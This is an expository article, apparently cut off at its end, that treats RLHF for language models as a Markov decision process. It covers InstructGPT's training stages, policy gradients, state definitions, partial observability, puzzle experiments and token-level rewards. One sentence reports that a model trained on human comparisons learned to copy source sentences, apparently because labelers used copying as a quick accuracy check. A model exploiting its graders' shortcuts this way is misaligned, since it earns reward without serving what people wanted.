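# Markov decision processes and policy optimisation in reinforcement learning from human feedback

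## Training language models on human preferences as a decision problem

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare several of the model's answers to the same request. A second model learns from those comparisons to score any answer, and a training algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher on average. OpenAI used the method for ChatGPT in 2022.

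Reinforcement learning is the study of how a system can learn what to do from rewards. Researchers usually state its problems as Markov decision processes, a model that goes back to work in the 1950s on repairing machines and mailing catalogues. To apply this model to text, researchers treat writing a response as a series of choices and the language model as the rule for making them. The definitions matter because some parts of the model fit text exactly and others only loosely.

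### From next-token prediction to human preferences

A language model takes in a stretch of text and puts out a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or part of a word, and a vocabulary holds tens of thousands of them. To produce a response, a program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, runs the model again on the longer text, and goes on until an end marker comes up or the response reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole response y = y_1 ... y_T to a prompt x is therefore a product with one factor for each token:

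π_θ(y|x) = π_θ(y_1|x) × π_θ(y_2|x y_1) × π_θ(y_3|x y_1 y_2) × ...

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Pretraining sets them so that the model gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting model continues text well but is a poor assistant. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A freshly pretrained model might follow it with the same question about Germany and then Italy, because lists of questions are common on web pages.

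The standard remedy has three stages. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the version that others copied and used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into a family of models named InstructGPT. In the first stage, the model learned to imitate good responses written by about 40 contractors, using a training set of some 13,000 prompts. This training worked much like pretraining, by raising the probability of each token the human wrote. A model trained this way answers questions, but a demonstration shows only one acceptable answer and doesn't show which of two other answers is worse.

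The contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' responses to each of about 33,000 further prompts. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number that is higher for the sort of response the contractors preferred.

The last stage, reinforcement learning, used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The language model wrote a response to a prompt, and the reward model scored it. The proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm then adjusted θ to make high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting from the reference model, a frozen copy of the language model from before this stage.

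Contractors preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. These figures reflect the combined effect of all InstructGPT's training stages, since GPT-3 had been through none of them. Ouyang and colleagues also report that models trained only on demonstrations beat GPT-3 and that models further trained with PPO beat those, which is evidence for the reinforcement learning stage in particular. The main judges came from the same pool of people whose preferences were used to train the reward model, which is some reason for suspicion, but a separate group who had produced no training data ranked the models in much the same way.

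### Where ordinary gradient descent stops short

Neural networks normally learn by gradient descent. This means defining a loss, a number that measures how badly the network is doing, computing its derivative with respect to every parameter, and moving each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The imitation stage works this way. The text is fixed in advance and the model's probability for that text is a smooth function of θ, so the derivative can be computed directly.

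In the reinforcement learning stage, the model generates text by random sampling, and the reward depends on the text generated. Suppose the model gives token A a probability of 0.6 and token B a probability of 0.4. A computer samples a token by picking a random number u between 0 and 1 and writing A if u is below 0.6, and B otherwise. If u is 0.3, the token is A. A small change to the parameters θ that raises the probability of A to 0.61 leaves the token and its reward unchanged, so the derivative of the reward is zero and gradient descent has no direction to follow. If u were 0.605, the same change would switch the token from B to A and the reward would jump. For a given u, the reward is therefore constant in θ except at sudden jumps.

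*Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev et al., 2026) identifies token sampling as the step that gradients cannot pass through. The language model computes a score for each token from its internal state, samples a token using those scores, and converts that token into a vector that feeds into the next internal state. Every step except the sampling is differentiable. The reward model is not the obstacle, because it is a neural network and therefore also differentiable.

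The *average* reward changes smoothly as the model's response probabilities change, so it has a slope. If response A earns more than response B, for example, shifting probability from B to A raises the average. Ordinary calculus would give the exact slope if one could list every possible response with its reward and probability, but there are far too many. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 write continuations of 24 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows about 7 × 10^112 different continuations. One must therefore estimate the slope from a small number of sampled responses.

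Replacing the random draw of each token with a smooth approximation keeps the chain of derivatives intact. The 2026 paper *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* uses a "Gumbel-Softmax relaxation" to obtain the gradient of a safety score on generated text. This replaces each drawn token with a weighted blend of tokens that puts nearly all its weight on one, so the derivative can run from the score back to the parameters. The method is only an approximation, and the scorer must be differentiable and accept blends of the language model's tokens. In that paper, the scorer had a different vocabulary from the language model, so the method needed an extra matrix to match up the tokens they had in common.

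RLHF mostly uses the score-function estimator, the basis of policy gradient methods. The estimator needs derivatives only of the model's probabilities and treats the reward as a number. The survey *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (2022) calls the reward a "black-box", and Asadulaev and colleagues note that it need not be continuous. The estimates are noisy because they use how high the reward was but not how it would have changed had the response been slightly different.

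### The Markov decision process

Policy gradient methods apply to a general class of problems, and the class is easier to see without any language in it. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* uses a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its battery is either high or low. It can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and on a low battery it can also go and recharge. Searching drains the battery, and if a low battery runs out, somebody has to rescue the robot, at a cost of 3. Each can is worth 1. With illustrative numbers in place of the chapter's symbols, the robot's situation looks like this:

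| Battery now | Action | Battery next | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | search | high | 0.7 | 2 |
| high | search | low | 0.3 | 2 |
| high | wait | high | 1 | 1 |
| low | search | low | 0.8 | 2 |
| low | search | high, after a rescue | 0.2 | −3 |
| low | wait | low | 1 | 1 |
| low | recharge | high | 1 | 0 |

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of six things, written together as (S, A, P, R, ρ_0, γ):

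- S is the set of states, here high and low.
- A is the set of actions: search, wait and recharge. Which of them are available may depend on the state.
- P gives the transition probabilities. P(s′|s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′, and it depends on nothing earlier than s and a, which is the Markov property.
- R is the reward function, which attaches a number r to each step.
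- ρ_0 is the starting distribution, the probability of beginning in each state. Let the robot always start with a high battery.
- γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1. A reward that arrives t steps after the start counts for γ^t of its face value.

These six define the problem. What the robot does about it is a *policy*, a rule π(a|s) giving the probability of each action in each state. Take a policy that always searches on a high battery, and on a low one searches with probability θ and recharges otherwise. Running a policy from start to finish produces a *trajectory* τ, the sequence of states and actions that actually occurred, and the sum of the rewards along it, discounted if γ is below 1, is the *return* R(τ). (The letter R does double duty in the literature. With a trajectory in the brackets it means the total.)

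Let a shift last two steps, with γ = 1 and θ = 0.5. In 70% of shifts the battery survives the first search and the robot searches again, for a return of 4. In 12% the battery drops to low, the robot searches anyway and gets away with it, again for 4. In 3% it searches on a low battery and runs flat, which leaves 2 − 3 = −1. In the other 15% it recharges and ends with 2. The average of these, weighted by how often each happens, is the *expected return*:

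J(θ) = E[R(τ)], with τ sampled from π_θ

and for the robot it comes to 0.82 × 4 + 0.03 × (−1) + 0.15 × 2 = 3.55. For other values of θ the same sum gives J(θ) = 3.4 + 0.3θ. So the slope is 0.3, searching more on a low battery pays on a shift this short, and the best policy of this form has θ = 1 and an expected return of 3.7. Reinforcement learning tries to find such improvements when nobody can write the formula down and the learner has only trajectories and their returns to go on.

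The discount factor γ will play little part from here on. Barto explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that discounting is the mathematically simplest way to handle interactions that may go on without limit, and that γ can be 1 when every run ends after finitely many steps. Language model responses do end, and Lambert reports that RLHF in practice sets γ = 1 because the response is judged as a whole.

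For a language model, the most direct translation makes the prompt and the tokens so far the state, the next token the action, and the model itself the policy. A trajectory is then a prompt with its full response, and the quantity that training tries to raise is

J(θ) = E[R(x, y)], with x drawn from a set of prompts and y from π_θ(·|x)

which is the form in which Ziegler and colleagues wrote it. Nobody computes this average exactly. One samples a batch of prompts and responses, scores them and takes the mean.

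### Origins

Bellman (1957), in *A Markovian Decision Process*, studied equations that arise when a factory must decide, item after item, whether to keep a machine running, inspect it or replace parts. The state was the number of items made since each possible source of trouble was last inspected, and the equations derived the best plan for N items from the best plan for N − 1. Ronald Howard came to the same kind of problem through Sears, Roebuck's mail-order business, which had to decide which customers should get a catalogue. Howard (2002) recalled a model with about 50 customer states, a transition each season and a reward equal to the profit less the cost of the catalogues. The best policy accepted lower immediate returns in exchange for better customer states later, and the predicted gain was several million dollars a year. This work led him to policy iteration, a method of improving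 a policy directly, which he published in a 1960 book. He had not known of Bellman's ideas on the subject, although he thought his adviser might have.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) studied tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot easily write a formula for it. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, asked which was better, and fitted a reward function to the answers while training the policy against it. Feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions was enough, and a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human time. Ziegler and colleagues applied the approach to a pretrained language model. With 5,000 comparisons, they got continuations in a requested style that people preferred to the original model's 86% of the time. With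 60,000, they got summaries that mostly copied whole sentences from the source, possibly because copying is a safe way to be accurate and some labelers used it as a quick check for accuracy. Ouyang and colleagues then extended the method from a few set tasks to the wide range of requests that customers send.

The reward in J(θ) need not come from people. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a unit test, a mathematical verifier and a rule-based score as alternatives to a preference model, with the estimator unchanged. Lambert dates the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" to the Tülu 3 project of autumn 2024, and describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 largely on this method, using about 5% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. That share has since grown considerably across the field. The final stage of R1's training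 combined both sources of reward, with checkers for reasoning problems and preference-based reward models for general requests. When people want only a correct answer, a checker removes the doubt about whether a reward model has captured what they want, but it cannot assess qualities such as the tone of a condolence letter.

### A two-token example

The later definitions are easier to test on a model small enough to work through by hand. This one has a single prompt, x, and a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B, and every response is exactly two tokens long. Three probabilities define its policy. The first token is A with probability π(A|x) = 0.6. The second token is A with probability π(A|xA) = 0.5 if the first was A, and π(A|xB) = 0.25 if the first was B. The only reward comes when the response is complete, and γ = 1, so the return equals that reward.

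| Response | Probability | Reward | Probability × reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| AB | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| BA | 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| BB | 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 |

The expected return J is the sum of the last column, 0.9. A policy that always wrote BB would get 2, the maximum. One that always wrote AA would get 1, which is better than the starting policy's 0.9 but only half the maximum.

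There is usually more than one way to improve the policy. The model could make better use of a weak first token by always following an initial A with another A, which would raise J to 1.2 if everything else stayed the same. It could also choose the better first token, B, more often. Cutting π(A|x) from 0.6 to 0.3 would raise J to 1.2 as well, with both second-token probabilities unchanged. Training has to find such changes from samples, and small samples are unreliable. Four draws of AA, BB, AB and AA would give an estimate of 1.0 for J, which is close to the true value. Another four draws from the same policy might be AB, BA, AA and AB, which average 0.25 and include no example of BB.

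## States and the Markov property

For the can-collecting robot, a search that starts on a high battery leaves the battery high with probability 0.7, whatever the robot did earlier in its shift. This is the Markov property. A process with states and actions has it when

P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t, s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, ..., s_0) = P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

so that anyone who knows the present state and action can forecast the next state as well as someone who knows the entire past. The reward at each step must likewise depend only on the present state and action.

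A real robot would probably violate the Markov property. A freshly charged battery is more likely to last through a search than one that has already lasted through three, yet the robot's table labels both "high". Recording the charge as a percentage would restore the property, or nearly so. Whether a process is Markov therefore depends on how its state is defined. This choice matters because a policy π(a|s) takes only the state as input. If the states are Markov, the best such policy achieves as much reward as the best rule that uses the full history. Otherwise, it may achieve less.

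### Why the last token is not enough

The last token alone is too small a state for text generation. "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Germany is" both end in "is", but "Paris" is a good next token only for the first. A policy whose input is only "is" has to give the same probabilities both times, so if the two sentences are equally common, it will be right at most half the time. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make the same point with a sentence that has reached "quick brown", where "brown" alone would leave out too much of the history. They use the whole context window as the state. This is the fixed number of token positions that the model accepts as input, with blanks in the positions still to come.

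The equation above holds even if the state is only the last token. The action is the next token, so it becomes the next state regardless of what came before. However, the condition on the reward fails with this choice of state.

To show this, the two-token model has to write a third token, because when it picks the second, the first is the only text so far. Suppose the reward is 1 if the third token repeats the first and 0 otherwise. After two tokens the text is AA, AB or BB with probability 0.3 each, and BA with probability 0.1. A policy that uses the whole text can repeat the first token every time and get a return of 1. A policy that uses only the last token does best by writing A after an A, which is right for AA and wrong for BA. After a B, it is right half the time whatever it writes. Its expected return is therefore 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.

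The usual state for text is therefore the prompt with all the tokens so far, s_t = (x, y_1, ..., y_{t−1}).

### When the state is the whole history

This choice guarantees the Markov property. The left side of the equation conditions on the full history and the right side on the present state, so the two sides are identical if the present state contains the full history. Any process, not just text generation, can be made Markov this way, so the property is a substantive assumption only when the state contains less information than the history.

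Suppose balls are drawn one at a time, without replacement, from an urn holding ten red and ten green balls. The colour of the last ball is not a Markov state, because the odds for the next draw depend on every ball already drawn. The full list of draws is trivially a Markov state, and so is the number of balls of each colour left in the urn. The counts are much more compact, since after ten draws there are 1,024 possible lists but only 11 possible counts. Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, give the general condition for such a compact state, which is that any two histories that map to the same state must lead to the same probabilities for what comes next and for the rewards.

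Calling token generation a Markov decision process is thus correct, but it implies very little. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, go further and call the process degenerate. They argue that it reduces to a contextual bandit, a one-step problem in which the whole response is a single action, because the state is just the sequence of past actions and the final reward is spread evenly over the tokens.

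Using the history as the state also has practical drawbacks. Each new token lengthens the state, so no state occurs twice within a response, and two responses to a prompt share states only up to the point where they first differ. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) add in *The Markovian Thinker* that the state can grow without limit. In the transformers behind most language models, computation grows with the square of the text's length, so a model that reasons for tens of thousands of tokens before it answers needs a great deal of computation.

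### When the text is not the whole history

The guarantee also assumes that the text contains everything that affects later events and rewards. In practice it often doesn't.

Long conversations are the simplest case. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, report that practitioners often cut the context to a fixed window to save memory and computation, which may discard earlier tokens that matter. Suppose a user mentions a nut allergy in the first message and asks for a recipe after that message has dropped out of the window. The model's input is now the same as for a user with no allergy, but the same recipe deserves a different reward. (If the reward model also received only the window, the process would be Markov again, and the training would ignore allergies.)

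Some training set-ups use prompts that leave out older history. *RewardFlow* (2026) uses one for ALFWorld, a simulated household in which a language model does chores through text commands. The prompt template includes the task, the number of steps so far, the current observation, and only the most recent earlier observations and actions. If the model opened an empty drawer before those steps, the prompt may not mention it, and the model may well open the drawer again.

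Even a state that includes all the text can lack a fact that affects the reward, such as what kind of answer the user wants. Suppose 60% of the people who send a certain request want a short answer and 40% want a detailed one, and the reward is 1 if the answer suits the person and 0 if not. For a single reply this is still an MDP, because averaging over the users makes the expected reward a function of the text. The short answer has the higher expected reward, 0.6, and no policy can do better without more information. A policy that could first ask which kind of answer the person wants, with a penalty of 0.1 for the inconvenience, would get 0.9.

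Tools can also have state that the transcript does not show. For example, an account might lock after three failed logins. If every failed login is in the current transcript, the transcript determines whether the next wrong password will lock the account. But if an earlier training run left two failures on the counter and nobody reset it, a wrong password can lock the account in one run and not in another, even when the transcripts up to that point are identical. A complete history would therefore have to include the earlier runs.

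### Partially observable processes

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) describes situations like these. It adds to the six parts of an MDP a set of observations O and a rule Z that gives the probability of each observation in each state. The underlying states are Markov, but the policy receives only the observations. In the example of the user with an unstated goal, the state is the text together with what the user wants, and the observation is the text alone.

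A policy in a POMDP can use the history of observations or a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each possible hidden state. Suppose half of the users who want a short answer put the word "quick" in their request, and a tenth of the others do. When the word appears, the belief that the user wants a short answer rises from 60% to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.04), or about 88%. A belief computed this way contains all the information that past observations give about the hidden state, so it can serve as a Markov state.

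Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, formalise RLHF as a POMDP with one step per token, where the observation is the history of tokens. They hold that language needs partial observability and note that influences outside the text affect how people judge it. They do not specify what the hidden part of the state contains.

Most other work uses the plain MDP. This suits training on single responses with a reward model that takes only the prompt and response as input, because nothing relevant is hidden and the POMDP reduces to the MDP. If the aim is to serve the person who typed the prompt, some of the relevant state is hidden and the POMDP is the better description, but single-response training with such a reward model does not reward the policy for uncovering that state.

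### Board positions against lists of moves

Even a complete history can be a poor input to learn from. Yuan and Xie show this first on a combination lock with ten positions. At each position, one of two actions moves the lock forward and the other sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the lock opens. They trained two small neural networks on it with Q-learning, which estimates the expected return of each action. The network that received the current position learned to open the lock within 30,000 training steps, while the one that received the list of all previous actions still could not open it after 800,000.

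For a given lock, the list of actions determines the position, so the failing network had all the information it needed. But it had to learn which lists lead to the same position, and there are 512 different lists of nine actions and only ten positions.

Yuan and Xie then tested language models on three puzzles: Sudoku with six blanks, Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) and Futoshiki (a number grid with inequality signs). They briefly trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with about four billion parameters, on worked examples, then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a solved puzzle and 0 otherwise. One version received the starting board and the moves so far, another received only the current board, and a third received all the boards and moves so far. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded, with 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles.

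| Input to the model | Sudoku | Sokoban | Futoshiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting board and list of moves | 92.3 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| Current board only | 97.1 | 76.1 | 75.0 |
| All boards and moves so far | 91.1 | 57.4 | 44.4 |

(A more detailed table in the paper has 93.5, 2.3 and 0.1 in the top row, which changes nothing.)

On Sokoban and Futoshiki, most of the improvement comes from supplying the boards. Dropping the history adds a further 19 and 31 points respectively, and Yuan and Xie suspect that redundant history leads the model to learn accidental patterns. They also tested which inputs the version with the full record relied on, and found that it solved almost nothing without the current board. When given only the current board, it kept over half of its Futoshiki score but fell from 58.2% to 3.1% on Sokoban. The Sokoban drop fits badly with their reading that this version relied mainly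 on the current board, though the unfamiliar input format may have caused it.

The size of the gap varies with the puzzle and the training method. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a smaller model, lists of moves scored 0.0% on Sudoku against 86.0% for current boards, and 61.3% against 79.8% on Futoshiki. When Yuan and Xie dropped reinforcement learning and trained Qwen3-4B on a larger set of worked examples, lists of moves did nearly as well as current boards on Futoshiki, at 57.9% against 62.5%, but still far worse on Sokoban, at 2.2% against 56.2%. So learning from a rare reward accounts for only part of the trouble with histories.

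The main limitation is that the models had to give each move without written reasoning. Yuan and Xie imposed this rule because a model allowed to reason works out future boards in its text, in effect writing a compact state for itself, and solves the puzzle in one go. The results are strong evidence against lists of moves when models cannot do this, but much weaker evidence when they can. This also limits how far they support the broader claim in the paper's title, that the missing states explain a ceiling on what reinforcement learning can teach a language model.

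Yuan and Xie back the experiments with a theorem about how far the best policy found in training can fall short of the best possible one. For a task of H steps with deterministic transitions and rewards between 0 and 1,

shortfall ≤ H ε_opt + H C ε_stat

Here ε_opt is the error from imperfect optimisation, and ε_stat is the error in estimating from samples how good each action is. The factor C is large when the best policy often reaches situations that the policy in training rarely reaches. It is based on the ratio of the best policy's probability of reaching a situation and taking a given action there to the training policy's probability of doing the same. C is the root mean square of this ratio over the situations that arise in training, at the step and stage of training where that value is largest. More samples reduce ε_stat, so training needs more of them when C is large.

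A "situation" can be either a whole list of moves or a board. Suppose the best policy fills six Sudoku blanks in a fixed order, while the learner fills them correctly but in random order. The learner reproduces the fixed order with probability 1/720, so C is √720, or about 27, for lists of moves. For boards, C is only √60, or about 8, because many orders pass through the same boards. With ten blanks, C is about 1,900 for lists of moves and 35 for boards.

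These are upper bounds, so they show that a compact state allows a better guarantee, but they don't show that learning from histories must be slow. They also don't fully explain Yuan and Xie's lock example, because C is just as large for positions as for lists of actions. A learner that guesses at random can be at position five on step five only if every guess so far was right.

Using a compact state also requires a source for it. During reinforcement learning, the puzzle program provided the true boards. To replace the program afterwards, Yuan and Xie trained a separate model to predict each next board, using between 91,000 and 174,000 examples per puzzle. Prediction errors add a term 2H³ε_P to the bound, where H is the number of steps and ε_P is the probability of a wrong prediction. With ten steps and one error per thousand predictions, this term is already 2, while the maximum return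 is 10.

Yuan and Xie propose using the current code and its test output as the state for programming, and the results established so far as the state for mathematics. Nobody has an equivalent for a conversation about a divorce. A summary of the conversation is the natural candidate, but Yuan and Xie point out that a summary is not necessarily a Markov state, since it may merge histories that should lead to different continuations.

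### Letting the model write its own state

Delethink, a method from Aghajohari and colleagues, leaves the content of the state to the model. The model first writes a chunk of up to 8,000 tokens of reasoning. The program then clears the context and restarts the model with the question, the first hundred tokens of the reasoning, which may contain a plan, and the last 4,000 tokens. The model writes up to 4,000 more tokens, and the process repeats for at most five chunks, or 8,000 + 4 × 4,000 = 24,000 tokens in all. Anything the model will need later has to be in the text that is kept. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer, which favours reasoning that carries the necessary information forward.

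A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model trained with Delethink on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems did at least as well as the same model trained conventionally with 24,000 tokens of uninterrupted reasoning. When both models reasoned for longer than in training, the conventional one soon stopped improving, while the Delethink one kept improving up to 128,000 tokens.

The saving in computation grows with the length of the reasoning. At 24,000 tokens, a training step took 215 seconds instead of 248.5. For reasoning that averages around 95,000 tokens, Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training would take 7 months instead of 27 on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor.

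Deleting text does less damage here than in the nut allergy example, because the question stays in the context and the reward depends only on the question and the final answer. In principle, the deleted reasoning adds no information to the question, since a mathematics problem already determines its solution. But the reasoning records completed steps that a model with limited computation cannot easily redo. The Markov property concerns only information, not the computation needed to derive it, so it gives no guidance on how much text to carry over.

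That has to come from experiments. In those by Aghajohari and colleagues, chunks of 4,000 tokens with 2,000 carried over did almost as well as the standard setting, while chunks of 2,000 did clearly worse, though still better than the untrained model. They also looked for a task where the method would fail, and tested two larger models, without any Delethink training, on crosswords, where the solver must keep track of every word found so far. On 7 × 7 grids the models did about as well as with their full reasoning available, but on 14 × 14 grids they did worse, as one would expect if the filled-in grid no longer fits in the text carried over.

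Alternatively, the model can summarise its reasoning and continue from the summary, as in the InftyThink method. *InftyThink+* (2026) develops this method with reinforcement learning and compares it with Delethink. Aghajohari and colleagues do not expect their own approach to work for tasks such as finding facts in a long document, where the answer may depend on any part of the text.

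## Actions, transitions and episodes: one token, one response or one turn

Describing text generation as an MDP requires defining the state and what counts as one action. An action can be one token, one complete response, or one turn of an exchange in which a user or a tool replies before the model writes again. An *episode* is one run of the process from its starting state to its end. A 300-token answer is an episode of 300 steps if each action is a token, but of one step if the action is the whole response.

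| | Token-level | Response-level | Turn-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Prompt and tokens so far | Prompt | Prompt and all messages so far, including the latest reply |
| Action | Next token | Whole response | The model's whole next message |
| Transition | Appends the token, with certainty | None | Appends the message and a reply to it, which may be random |
| Episode ends | At the end marker or length limit | After the one action | At the final answer or a limit on turns |
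| Reward | Score of the response, on the last token; 0 before | Score of the response | Usually one score at the end, sometimes one per turn |

The zeros in the token-level column exclude the penalty that many programs apply at each token for moving away from the reference model. The end marker is itself a token, so stopping is one of the policy's actions, whereas the length limit is a rule of the decision process.

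### The same expected return from different parts

In the response-level formulation, the two-token model has four possible actions, and its expected return is the 0.9 worked out earlier. In the token-level formulation, one can work backwards from the second token:

- After an initial A, the policy writes A or B with equal probability, for an expected return of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.
- After an initial B, it writes B with probability 0.75, for an expected return of 0.75 × 2 = 1.5.
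- The first token is A with probability 0.6, so J = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.9.

The two always agree, because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities and both formulations count the same reward. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, prove the matching result for turns and tokens. The return and its gradient are the same in both descriptions if the reward and the stopping rules are the same and γ = 1. (The charge that the whole method reduces to supervised learning starts from a similar equivalence.)

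The response-level formulation has only one state, the prompt, and one expected return, 0.9, so it has no counterpart to the 0.5 and the 1.5. Those two values show that B is the better first token even though BA earns nothing, and an algorithm that uses such values needs the token-level formulation.

PPO, as usually applied to language models, treats each token as an action. It trains a critic, a second model that estimates the expected return from each partial response. REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method, needs only the probability of a response and its return, so it works in either formulation. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is harder to classify. It samples several responses to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. Lambert's *Lecture 3* lists it as response-level, which fits the way it assigns credit, since every token in a response gets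 the same amount. *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) classes it as token-level because it limits the change in each token's probability separately.

### What certain transitions allow

Unlike how often a search drains the can-collecting robot's battery, we don't have to estimate from experience what happens when a program appends "Paris" to "The capital of France is", because the resulting text is known in advance. *DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan and colleagues, 2024) relies on this in the theoretical version of its training method, which computes the best policy for a given reward without any data about transitions. Zhong and colleagues note that if the transitions were unknown, their guarantee would need an extra term for the error in estimating them.

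Deterministic transitions also make it possible to restart from any point in a response. A program can take any prefix and have the model continue it again, whereas a robot with a flat battery cannot easily return to the moment before its last search. To compare the first tokens in the two-token example without a critic, one could sample a hundred continuations after A and a hundred after B. The average rewards would be near 0.5 and 1.5. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes TreeRPO, which does this for reasoning problems. It samples a tree of continuations from intermediate steps and uses their average reward to judge each step. This requires generating extra text at every branch.

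Finally, the environment adds no randomness while the model writes, so a plan fixed in advance can earn as much reward as one that reacts along the way. In the two-token example, the best plan is BB. The response-level formulation therefore loses no achievable reward on single replies, even though it treats the whole text as one choice.

### The case for rewarding single tokens

Zhong and colleagues nonetheless argue that the token-level formulation is better, because it allows a reward for every token, which can make good responses far easier to find. They support this with a search problem in which the vocabulary has K tokens and every response is H tokens long. The reward for a token is the logarithm of the probability that a strong language model, such as GPT-4, gives it after the text so far, and the reward for a response is the sum of its token rewards. The learner has to find the best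 response by submitting responses one at a time, and for each it receives either the sum or all the separate token rewards.

A learner that sees only the sum of each response's token rewards may have to try all K^H responses. With the individual token rewards, it can rule out many at once. Suppose the best response has probability at least K^−ξ under the strong model, for some number ξ. Each further token multiplies a response's probability by at most 1, so if an opening is already less probable than K^−ξ, the learner can drop every response that begins with it. Zhong and colleagues conclude that K^(ξ+1) tries are enough, or K^H if that is smaller. In their illustration, K = 2, H = 3 and ξ = 1, so four tries are enough for eight responses.

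The formula is too low for long responses. For example, with a vocabulary of two tokens and a best response of 100 tokens whose probability is just over one half, ξ = 1 and the formula gives a limit of four tries. But an unlucky learner can go wrong at the first token on its first try, at the second token on its second try, and so on, because the rewards after a wrong token give no information about the right path. It may need about 100 tries. Counting the openings of each length separately gives a safe limit of H × K^(ξ+1). For the 24-token continuations of Ziegler and colleagues, with 50,257 possible tokens and ξ = 1, this limit is about 6 × 10^10 tries, far below the 7 × 10^112 possible responses.

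The assumptions are a more serious limitation. The argument assumes that the learner receives a reward for every token. If the only reward came at the end, the token-level formulation would also need K^H tries, so the advantage comes from richer feedback rather than smaller actions. The argument also requires every token reward to be zero or less, so that a response can never recover from a poor opening. People don't judge responses this way, since a joke may need a dull set-up. Finally, the K^H count applies to a learner that infers nothing about one response from another, whereas a neural network that learns to avoid one rude reply will usually avoid similar ones.

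### Reinforced Token Optimization

In practice, people compare whole responses, so the token rewards have to come from somewhere else. The method that Zhong and colleagues propose, Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), obtains them from a second language model. This model starts as a copy of the reference model and trains on the human comparisons by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model. RTO then runs PPO with this reward for each token:

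0.05 × log(π_DPO / π_ref) − 0.01 × log(π_θ / π_ref)

where each π is the probability that the model in question gives the token after the text so far. On the last token, RTO adds the score from an ordinary reward model. If the DPO model gives a token probability 0.4 and the reference model gives it 0.2, the first term is 0.05 × log 2, or about 0.035. The second term is the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model.

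The first term has a theoretical basis that depends on deterministic transitions. For the policy that best balances reward against the penalty, the scaled log ratios in a response add up to its total reward minus an amount that depends only on the prompt. Random transitions would add a term for good or bad luck. The identity covers only the total reward. Comparisons of whole responses give no direct evidence about how to divide that total among tokens, and RTO takes its division from the DPO model's probabilities.

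The main experiments used Llama-3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, and UltraFeedback, a preference dataset. The table gives percentage win rates on two benchmarks of general requests, where a language model judges the answers. Both sets of win rates are adjusted so that long or elaborately formatted answers gain no unfair advantage. SimPO is a variant of DPO that needs no reference model.

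| Training method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 13.2 | 9.2 |
| DPO | 17.4 | 13.2 |
| SimPO | 25.5 | 14.5 |
| PPO, score on the last token | 19.5 | 16.2 |
| RTO | 27.0 | 20.3 |
| RTO, rewards moved to the end of each sentence | 23.8 | 19.0 |
| RTO, rewards moved to the last token | 21.1 | 13.1 |
| RTO, total made equal to the reward model's score | 27.5 | 19.2 |

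Moving a reward to a later token, as the versions with delayed rewards do, doesn't change the return of any response. All three versions therefore have the same J(θ), but the one with a reward on each token did best on both benchmarks. In the last row, the token rewards cancel out over the whole response, so the return is just the reward model's score, and the results are about as good as RTO's. The benefit therefore seems to come from when the rewards arrive rather than from a better measure of quality.

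Zhong and colleagues also report that RTO matched PPO with about an eighth of the data, but their PPO baseline may have been weak. In a smaller experiment on summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred RTO's summaries to PPO's in 67 of 100 cases. It also preferred the starting model's summaries to PPO's in 59 of 100, which suggests that PPO had made the model worse.

### The case for the whole response

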